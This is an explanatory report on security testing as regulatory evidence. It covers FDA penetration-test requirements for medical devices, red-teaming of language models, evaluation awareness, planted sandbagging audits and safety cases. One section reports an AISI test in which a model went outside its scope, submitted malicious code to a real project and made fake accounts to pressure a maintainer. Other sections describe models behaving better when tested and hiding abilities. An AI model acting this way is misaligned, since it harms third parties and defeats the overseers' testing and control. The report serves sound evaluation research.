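The regime is hard for outsiders to judge because the results are secret. Before the 2023 cycle, the UK regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish the general lessons, without naming firms. Supervisors have good reasons for keeping the rest confidential, since a detailed report on a bank's weaknesses would help an attacker, and a bank that expected bad publicity would be less willing to let testers try hard. But these reasons do not apply to combined figures for all banks, so the regulators could publish how many flags testers reached, how often they needed leg-ups and what share of their steps the defenders detected.

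## Penetration tests in medical device submissions

A company that makes insulin pumps or patient monitors must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, whereas banks stay open while their supervisors read the test results. The FDA expects the company's evidence to include a penetration test report.

### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this definition broadly in its guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), under which even a USB port that only repair staff use makes a device capable of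 connecting.

A company that applies to sell a cyber device must do four things:

- It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- It must maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must also issue updates on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.
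- It must provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device, including those from other suppliers.
- It must comply with any further requirements that the government sets by regulation.

These requirements have been on the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist since 1 October 2023, a change that *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) had explained in the spring. Staff use the checklist to turn away incomplete applications before reviewing them in depth.

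The FDA asks for penetration tests in its guidance, but Section 524B itself does not mention them. The agency last revised the guidance on 3 February 2026, mainly to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way of meeting the law, but if it files no penetration test, it has to convince the reviewers with other evidence.

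Section 524B applies only when a company files an application. Hospitals can keep using a pump that the FDA cleared in 2019, and its manufacturer does not have to comply with the section until it makes a change that requires a new application.

### What the test report must contain

The FDA recommends that a penetration test report cover five things:

- how independent and how technically expert the testers were
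- the scope of the test
- how long it lasted
- the methods they used
- the results, findings and observations

A reviewer needs most of these five items to judge the test's detection power. If two testers spent four days on a pump's wireless connection and never opened its case, a clean result is weak evidence about attacks through the circuit board. But the FDA does not ask for an estimate of detection power, and it sets no minimum test length or level of tester experience, while the EU's rules for banks set both. A manufacturer could report all five items for a very weak test, but an honest report would show the reviewer how weak it was.

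The testers may be the manufacturer's own employees, as long as the report states how independent they are of the device's designers. The FDA thinks outside testers may sometimes be necessary. A manufacturer that uses them should file their original report, so that the regulator also sees the flaws they rated low, which a summary could omit.

The manufacturer should add its own assessment of the findings and justify any decision not to fix one. If it postpones a fix to a later release, it should say when that release will come out, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long the update will take to reach them. These details matter because a fix planned for the next version could reach new pumps next month but never reach those already in hospitals.

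The manufacturer still chooses and pays the testers, as merchants that accept card payments do. The FDA wants all security test reports included in the submission, but a reviewer cannot easily tell if an unfavourable one is missing.

Besides penetration testing, the FDA recommends that manufacturers fuzz the device, scan it for known vulnerabilities, look for flaws that an attacker could chain together, and analyse the program for passwords written into the code. The last of these could find the secret master password in the earlier example.

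### What else is in the file

The other documents help a reviewer see what the penetration test left out.

| Document | What it contains | How it helps in reading the test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The ways someone could attack the device, and the manufacturer's assumptions about where people will use it | Shows which attacks the testers should have tried |
| Risk assessment | Each risk before and after protective measures, rated by how easily someone could exploit it | Shows why the manufacturer accepted a remaining flaw |
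| Software bill of materials | Every component, with its level of support and the date support ends | Identifies bought-in software that the testers may not have examined |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and explanations of the device's connections, its update process and attacks that could harm several patients | Shows whether the scope left out a connected system |
| Cybersecurity management plan | Who watches for new vulnerabilities, how often the manufacturer retests, and how quickly it can deliver updates | Covers the period after the test |

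In an ordinary penetration test, the client and testers can agree to assume a weak attacker. The FDA recommends that device manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages. A manufacturer that follows this advice cannot rely on the hospital's firewall to protect a pump that accepts any command.

The FDA wants manufacturers to rate security risks by how easy they are to exploit, because it does not believe that anyone can calculate the probability of an attack from past data or models. It also expects exploitation to get easier over a device's life, so if a penetration tester managed to exploit a flaw, the manufacturer should assume that attackers will become more able to do so. A minor bug may also need a new assessment. An error that freezes a monitor for a second once a year might be tolerable as an accident, but an attacker who learns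 how to trigger it could freeze the monitor continuously.

One of the architecture views covers harm to several patients at once. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient. Testers who examine a single monitor on a bench may find the flaw that makes it restart and still rate it as minor.

The manufacturer should let the reviewer trace each threat to the measure that controls it and to the test of that measure. Suppose the threat model for an insulin pump includes an attacker who records a dosing command and sends it again. If the testers attacked only the USB port, the reviewer can see with that tracing that nobody has tested the protection against repeated commands. The penetration test report alone would not reveal this gap unless the reviewer already knew how the pump worked.

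The FDA also asks for some of the evidence preferred by people who would judge a company by how it repairs its flaws. Manufacturers should report the percentage of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, how long this took, and how long the patches then took to reach devices in use. If a company takes 60 days on average to write a patch and hospitals take another 120 to install it, patients are exposed for about six months after the company learns of a flaw. A company with no earlier version of its device on the market may not have these figures.

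Manufacturers should submit more documentation for devices with greater cybersecurity risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little, but one that controls another device needs much more. For experimental devices in clinical trials, the FDA says test reports could be helpful but does not specifically recommend filing them. Patients may therefore use a device in a trial before the FDA has seen any penetration test results for it.

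### How reviewers judge "reasonable assurance"

The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure and sets no passing score for reasonable assurance. Reviewers judge from the whole file whether the protections are adequate for what the device does and where people will use it.

Most devices that need FDA review reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. This comparison alone could set a very low standard for security, because an old predicate may have had hardly any protection. The FDA therefore also considers what has changed since the predicate went on sale, such as new threats, new connections and components that their suppliers no longer support.

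In its example, a reviewer notices that software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently identified threat. The FDA may then ask for more performance data. If the manufacturer's answer is inadequate, the agency would likely find the software not substantially equivalent, so the company could not sell it on the basis of that submission.

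A thin penetration test report can presumably lead to the same sequence. The reviewer asks what the testers left out, the manufacturer supplies more evidence or commissions another test, and the FDA refuses clearance if the gap still matters. The FDA therefore has more power to demand better evidence than a bank relying on a merchant's scan usually has. Manufacturers also have a reason to file a thorough report, since every round of questions delays sales.

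Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly reviewers use this power. As with the bank tests, there is good reason to keep the reports secret, but the FDA could publish how often it asks for more security testing and how often it refuses a device because of the answer.

### A test of the regime: SweynTooth

In March 2020 the FDA issued a safety communication about SweynTooth, a family of 12 vulnerabilities in the Bluetooth Low Energy software supplied by several chip manufacturers. An attacker within radio range could crash or freeze some devices and bypass the security of others. The FDA listed pacemakers, insulin pumps and glucose monitors among the devices that might be affected, but knew of no confirmed harm to patients.

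SweynTooth is a real set of flaws that can be compared with the file a manufacturer would submit now. It does not show that the current regime failed, because the affected devices reached the market before section 524B existed.

A penetration test of an insulin pump would probably have missed SweynTooth, a set of flaws in the software of Bluetooth chips. Another company wrote that software, and testers with a few weeks for the whole pump would have had little reason to examine a standard chip. A scan for known vulnerabilities could not have found the flaws before they were discovered. Fuzzing had a better chance, since researchers discovered them by sending chips malformed or unexpected Bluetooth messages. The FDA now recommends fuzz testing, but a manufacturer that fuzzed only its own software would still have missed the flaws.

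In 2020, after the discovery, manufacturers had to work out which of their products contained the affected chips. With an accurate software bill of materials, they could have searched for the component by name, but only if the list included software inside chips bought from a supplier.

The FDA now also advises manufacturers to consider adding their own protection beneath Bluetooth Low Energy, in case someone finds a flaw in Bluetooth itself. A pump that separately checks who sent a dosing command would reject a forged one even if an attacker got past Bluetooth's security. The pump might still crash, so the manufacturer would also need a way to update it. For flaws of this kind, the component list, the extra protection and the update plan would probably help patients more than the penetration test.

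### Approving future changes in advance

When a change to a device requires a new submission, the amount of security evidence the FDA wants depends on the change. A new encryption method, a new kind of connection or a different update process calls for the full set of documents. For changes unlikely to affect security, the manufacturer can file a shorter set. The FDA's examples include new materials and an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections the same.

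Repeated submissions are a particular burden for developers of AI devices, who may want to retrain a model every few months. The law that created section 524B also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

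The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides them into three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is the protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, performance tests and release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol could require the company to test each new version on 2,000 images not used for training, and to release the version only if it detects at least 92% of pneumonia cases and does no worse than the old version in any age group. The company could not use the plan to add lung cancer detection, because the FDA did not approve that change.

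Testing every new version before release addresses stale test results better than a fixed expiry date does. But the FDA no longer sees each result before the new version affects patients, which makes the protocol more important. Even a small chance that a worse version will pass adds up over many updates, as in the customer portal example. A company that keeps using the same 2,000 images may also gradually select models that do well on those images and worse on others. The FDA could reduce both problems by requiring fresh test images and a comparison of every version with the one it originally approved.

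Accuracy tests do not measure resistance to attack. The FDA assumes that changing an algorithm is unlikely to affect security. That may be reasonable for software that marks X-rays, but it is much less reasonable for a language model, because retraining can change which instructions the model follows even if the surrounding software and its connections stay the same. A change plan for a medical chatbot should therefore include attack tests as well as medical questions.

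In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers how developers should describe the model and its data, validate its performance and monitor it after release. The draft also identifies threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

### Two advisory meetings on generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024, on generative AI devices. According to a summary by the Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, the FDA suggested in its document for the meeting that existing quantitative tests might not be enough to ensure safe use. It proposed adding qualitative methods, chosen to suit the product, to describe how independently a model acts and how well people can understand its workings. Manufacturers should also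 ask whether generative AI is suitable for the task and whether it would put the device in a higher risk class.

A percentage score is useful because a regulator cannot tell from a qualitative description of a model how often errors happen. Doubts about quantitative tests are still understandable. A radiologist can score the answer from software that marks pneumonia as right or wrong, but a chatbot can answer the same question in thousands of ways, some of them correct but misleading, and may answer differently the next day.

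The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that experts at the meeting worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The companies behind those chatbots do not file FDA submissions, so better evidence in submissions would not solve this problem.

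*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company, reports that by late September 2026 the FDA had taken no public action specific to mental health in response to the meeting. However, the agency's device centre lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing.

A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device by September 2026. By then it had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use other kinds of AI. That month it cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The tool marks suspected abnormalities and does not write reports.

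Several companies developing software that drafts reports have received a "breakthrough" designation, most recently Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in review. It does not mean that the agency has found the device safe or allowed its sale.

### Examining a model like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. The paper is the best public indication of what the agency is considering, but the FDA says on the paper's page that it is not guidance, even in draft, and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect.

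*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, says the FDA's paper would grade a device on two scales: how independently the software acts, from giving information to taking action without supervision, and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. A program that explains a hay fever leaflet would need much less evidence than one that adjusts insulin doses by itself, even if both used the same language model.

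Because testers cannot try every possible conversation, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment inspired by how doctors qualify. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the developer would first test the model on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results in clinical use.

The comparison with doctors is partly useful. Medical examiners also test a small sample of what a doctor will face, and rely on supervision and complaints to find problems the exam misses. But they know from long experience what a good exam result implies about a person. A model may have been trained on the exam questions, or may answer a difficult question well and then fail on an easy one with unusual wording. A doctor also remains the same person after qualifying, while a developer can replace a tested model overnight.

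Many device companies will build on someone else's model, and may not know how it works or when it changes. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files about their models, which reviewers could consult when a device company applies. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. A confidential file would help most if it had to record every change to the model, because otherwise the FDA could be reading about a version that the device no longer uses.

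The most important suggestion, noted in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. A good statistical argument supports this. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 realistic conversations would have a 97% chance of finding nothing. If patients have a million conversations with it each month, about ten will contain dangerous advice that monitoring could detect.

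Monitoring depends on someone noticing the wrong answers. A patient who gets a confident, plausible and wrong answer may never report it. If there are ten such answers a month and patients report only one in ten, the company hears about one. Monitoring also finds dangerous answers only after patients have received them, so it would be a fair substitute for some testing of a program that explains leaflets, but a poor one for software that controls a drug.

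The FDA is already trying a version of this approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts selected digital devices from some premarket requirements while their makers collect data from real use. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reported the first selection in July. According to MedTech Dive, another participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. The pilot could show how many failures monitoring catches if someone reviews a random sample of the conversations that nobody complained about.

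Patients, health providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, wants predetermined change control plans for generative AI devices (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). For such a plan to work, a manufacturer would have to describe in advance both the changes and the tests that would detect a bad one. This is feasible when the manufacturer controls the retraining, but much harder when another company changes the underlying model. A sensible plan would therefore keep the device on a fixed version until the new one has passed the tests.

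## What experiments show about red-teaming language models

A regulator who asks for security evidence about a product built on a language model, such as a medical chatbot, will probably receive red-team results. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor has since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what a report should contain.

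All six exercises revealed risky or harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Releasing the models would be reasonable if the developers had fixed the problems first, but outsiders often could not tell whether they had, because the companies had no standard way of reporting whether their fixes had worked.

### How an exercise runs

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe one developer's procedure. Company staff first decide which harms to look for, based on early test results, expected uses and problems with earlier products. Ideally, they write down a question for each area about who might be harmed, by what, and by whom.

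The company developing a model makes the first choice of which areas to test, as the client does in a penetration test, and then recruits testers to match. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to areas such as natural science and cybersecurity. It was more concerned with misinformation and bias for its image generator, DALL-E 3. Outside experts can suggest further areas once they start.

The company also decides which version the testers will attack.

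| What the testers receive | What they can learn | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | What help the model could give if its safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work, and abilities that later training adds |
| A model with some safeguards, such as refusal training | Whether the model refuses when it should | Most protections outside the model |
| A nearly finished product with its filters | Whether the safeguards hold up together | Some protections that operate only after release, such as action against abusive accounts |
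| The released product | How everything works for real users | Nothing in the product, but users have already met any flaws |

A regulator learns almost nothing about the safeguards from a report on the first of these versions, and a report on the third does not show how dangerous the model would be without them.

Testers also need enough time and attempts. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the companies red-teamed for six or seven months before release. Some of the hurried crowdworkers kept eliciting the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that are harder to elicit may have gone untested. The number of attempts also matters because an attack that rarely works will usually succeed if someone repeats it enough.

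Testers may write their attacks by hand, generate them with a program, or do both. Simple methods are often enough. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's own red team, describes a model that accepted text and pictures. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture.

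For each finding, OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, and how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI staff then decide whether the answer breaks the company's rules. If no rule covers it, they may have to write one. Penetration testers seldom have this problem, because the client already knows what counts as a failure, such as a stranger being able to read its customer database.

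Finally, the company can turn the testers' prompts into an automated test and run it on later versions. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like the ones its red-teamers had used. Rerunning such a test partly addresses a limitation that Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, which is that red-teaming tests a system at only one point in time. But the automated test only covers variations on attacks that somebody had already thought of.

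### Why the findings are harder to interpret

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some of its findings were typical of a penetration test report. One video application used an outdated component that let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The developers fixed this by updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

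Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model produces harmful text, testers may not know how likely the same prompt is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would have the same effect. Testers may also disagree about whether the text was harmful.

The first of these problems comes from the randomness of the output, and testers can reduce it by repeating each prompt. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and counted how often the images showed a boss or a secretary as a man or a woman. Fifty tries are enough to detect a strong tendency but give only a rough estimate of how often a rare output occurs. If a harmful answer appears once in 50 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%.

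Red-teaming results also depend on what counts as harm, which repeating the tests cannot settle. Of the 104 papers Feffer and colleagues reviewed, only 19 dealt purely with harms that hardly anyone would defend, such as leaking private information. Another 69 dealt purely with harms that depend on context or opinion, such as hate speech or violent images. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same prompts and report different failure rates because they graded the answers differently. Many developers now use a second language model as the grader. Microsoft's team found that this works for simple questions, such as whether an answer is sexually explicit, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

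Even a consistent grader may measure the wrong thing. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) had five small models summarise 250 invented résumés, each in four versions that differed only in a name and email address that suggested a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. On a common measure of summary quality, every model's summaries scored almost equally across the four groups. The researchers then gave the summaries to another language model that played a hiring manager. When it used summaries from the model with the best quality score, the simulated manager chose white applicants for interview at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. A simulated manager is a poor guide to how often real employers would discriminate, but the experiment shows that a model can pass a respectable fairness test and still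 produce summaries that lead to unequal decisions.

The third difference from penetration testing is that retraining a model to refuse a request usually makes the harmful answer rarer but not impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They conclude that developers should attack and repair the model over several rounds, aiming to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

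A statement that the developer "fixed" a jailbreak is incomplete without the attack's success rate before and after the fix, and the number of attempts behind each rate. It also matters whether the testers tried new attacks on the repaired model or only repeated their old ones, because researchers reported in 2025 that defences with strong published results failed against attackers who adapted to them.

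### When the choice of red team changes the result

Zollo and colleagues also tested how much a result depends on the attacker. They compared four chatbots to see which was most easily led into offensive statements about women. Following a well-known method, they used one language model, the attacker, to write questions such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?" and replaced GROUP with the name of a group. They then counted how often each chatbot's answers were toxic.

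The method does not specify an attacker model, so the researchers tried seven. Each wrote 1,000 question templates, which the researchers put to all four chatbots, making 28 pairings. Taken together, the results showed that Llama3-8B had the weakest protection. But a developer who had used only Mistral-7B as the attacker, a sensible choice, would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the fairest of the four.

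The form of the conversation had a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers put the hostile questions into longer exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the questions were asked alone, but more discriminatory when they came up during a conversation. Most fairness tests use single questions, even though most people who consult a chatbot about their health or homework ask several.

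These were small models, and the main experiment covered only one protected group, so rankings of larger chatbots may not flip in the same way. Human red teams will also differ from automated ones. Still, none of the choices that changed the ranking was careless or dishonest, and readers of an ordinary report would not have learned that a different choice would have reversed the conclusion. A developer who wanted a flattering result could try all seven attackers and publish the best one.

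Feffer and colleagues found that experts and crowdworkers explored different risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned assessment by over 100 experts, that a red team's results can change significantly depending on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model. They warn that a red team's failure to identify a risk does not imply that the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

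Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think that better attackers would solve only part of the problem. They argue that AI red teams concentrate too much on flaws in the model and neglect the people, software and institutions around it. They propose involving red teams in seven stages of a system's life, from deciding whether to use AI at all to retiring the system. They also propose standard forms for reporting flaws and continuous monitoring for changes in behaviour.

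The complaint about narrowness is fair. The outdated video component at Microsoft had nothing to do with the model, and testers who only typed prompts would not have found it. But Majumdar and colleagues do not test whether their proposed framework catches more flaws. Widening the term would also make it less useful to regulators, because "red-teaming" in a submission could mean a management workshop or six months of attacks by chemists. Feffer and colleagues already complained that the term was vague. It would be clearer to keep it for attacks and give the other activities their own names.

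### Models that recognise a test

A penetration tester can usually assume that the system will behave the same way for a real attacker as it did in the test. That assumption is no longer safe for language models, which may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Car regulators faced a version of this problem with Volkswagen. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the car's speed, steering wheel position and length of the drive. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had accurately measured a state that the cars were hardly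 ever in. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, without any plan to deceive, but this weakens a regulator's evidence about as much as deliberate cheating does. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that the model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

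Suppose a team has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw in a model that does not recognise the test, but there is a 60% chance that the model recognises it and behaves perfectly throughout. The team's overall chance of finding the flaw falls to 32%. If the model was as likely as not to have a flaw beforehand, a clean result lowers that probability to only 40%, compared with 17% for a model that could not recognise the test. Running more tests of the same kind will not help if the model recognises all of them.

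An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involved the opposite error. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and had the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the permitted scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. During this attack, it described real people as simulated characters in the exercise. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

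In AISI's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They took the summary the model had written of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue, this time with a simulator in place of the internet. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope.

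After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

A red team that only asked these models questions would have recorded mostly reassuring answers. The dangerous behaviour appeared when the models had a long task to finish, so regulators should be wary of question-and-answer results for any product that will act on its own.

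Evaluation awareness also made the study's results harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in this experiment, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A government institute with access to GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning therefore could not tell from this experiment how the model would behave in a real network.

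They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because Mythos 5 was wrong about what was simulated, and a model that harms people it mistakes for characters is still dangerous. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

### Searching for planted sandbagging

Sandbagging is a special case of the same problem, in which a model conceals what it can do. If a model does this on a test of dangerous skills, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) planted this behaviour in models to see whether auditors could find it. Earlier that year, Marks and colleagues had reported a related game in which teams searched a model for a planted hidden objective. Taylor and colleagues made the task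 harder by also letting the opposing side prepare models that looked suspicious but were not sandbagging.

In this game, the red team built the models and a blue team of three or four people audited them. The blue team received five models in the main game. Two of them sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret password, much as Volkswagen's cars performed differently outside the laboratory. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them unusual traits, such as frequent use of double negatives. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

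| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Access | Reading answers, trying prompts and examining the model's internal activity | Training the models as well |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. Calling every model a sandbagger would have got two right. The auditors had relied heavily on reading the models' answers, and the honest models' odd behavior misled them. Programs that checked the models' internal activity for signs of deception did better, but they also raised false alarms.

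Being able to train the models let the auditors identify the sandbagger they had missed. Training on one test question with its correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

The game measures detection power very imprecisely. The auditors caught one of two sandbaggers in the first phase, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer statistical guarantees with ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team. The red team was also trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, and a model that came to sandbag by accident could be easier to catch. The false accusations are still informative, since every honest model in this game set off a false alarm in the first phase.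 A regulator would need to know the false-alarm rate as well as the detection power, because testers could catch every sandbagger simply by accusing every model, which would be useless.

A regulator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to detect whether it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a copy of the model on correct examples from each test before measuring its abilities. If the training removes any concealment, the score is useful whether or not the model was sandbagging. They caution that this training may restore abilities more easily in models built to hide them behind a password than in models that began sandbagging on their own.

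### Which remedies would help

Feffer and colleagues listed questions for red teams to answer. Before the exercise, the team should state which version it will attack, which threat it is testing for and what would count as success. Afterwards, it should report the time, money and expertise it used, what it found, and who is responsible for fixing the problems. A regulator could immediately adopt most of this list as a reporting form at little cost.

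Standardising the attacks themselves is riskier. It would let a regulator compare products and stop developers from choosing a weak attacker, but developers would soon train their models against a fixed set of prompts, and the models might learn to recognise the prompts. The payment card council changes its test sites for a similar reason. Zollo and colleagues suggest using several methods together, and their results support this, since the weakest chatbot stood out when the results from all seven attackers were compared. A regulator could fix the number and variety of methods and have someone other than the developer choose new attacks for each test.

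Planted flaws would be most useful for estimating how much a red team misses, which red-team reports usually leave open. A third party could train some copies of a model to misbehave in known ways, leave others unchanged, and give them all to the testers unlabeled. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on the main round, or about six person-weeks, while a threat-led test at a bank takes at least 44. The 240 hours exclude building the models, and a useful estimate would need far more than five models. The result would also apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

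Deeper access has the best experimental support of these remedies, though it is thin. Testers with training access found a sandbagging model that 160 hours of other work had missed, and AISI could judge Opus 5.5's good behaviour properly only because it could read the model's reasoning. Developers have reasons to resist, since outsiders with this much access could leak trade secrets or dangerous information, but they could let testers work on the company's own premises or computers. At a minimum, a submission could state how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and how its behaviour differed when it did. A low figure would be only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

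The natural answer to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic, as emissions regulators did when they began measuring cars on the road. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that had extra training to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Tests that resembled real conversations might have caught this. A developer can also check for harms of this kind in a sample of real conversations after release.

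Realistic tests are much harder to arrange for a model that can attack computers. AISI's July test used a real internet connection, so a software maintainer outside the exercise became a target. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. Its follow-up study used a simulator, which kept everyone safe, but GPT-6 Astra recognised it too often. AISI is now working on more convincing simulations.

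## A safety case that uses red-team results: misuse safeguards

A safety case sets out, step by step, why a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. Most red-team reports leave readers to work out what the results prove, but in a safety case the developer has to explain it. A test result becomes one premise in the argument, and the developer has to defend the other premises too.

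### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that offshore operators submit safety cases to their regulator. An operator then had to explain why its own platform was safe, rather than just show that it had followed the rules. Britain's armed forces ask for the same kind of argument. Their Defence Standard 00-56, quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe in a particular use and setting.

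The manufacturer of an infusion pump might claim that nobody can change a patient's dose over the hospital network. It argues that every command affecting the dose goes through one program, and that this program rejects commands without a valid digital signature. As evidence, it offers a design diagram for the first point and a penetration test for the second.

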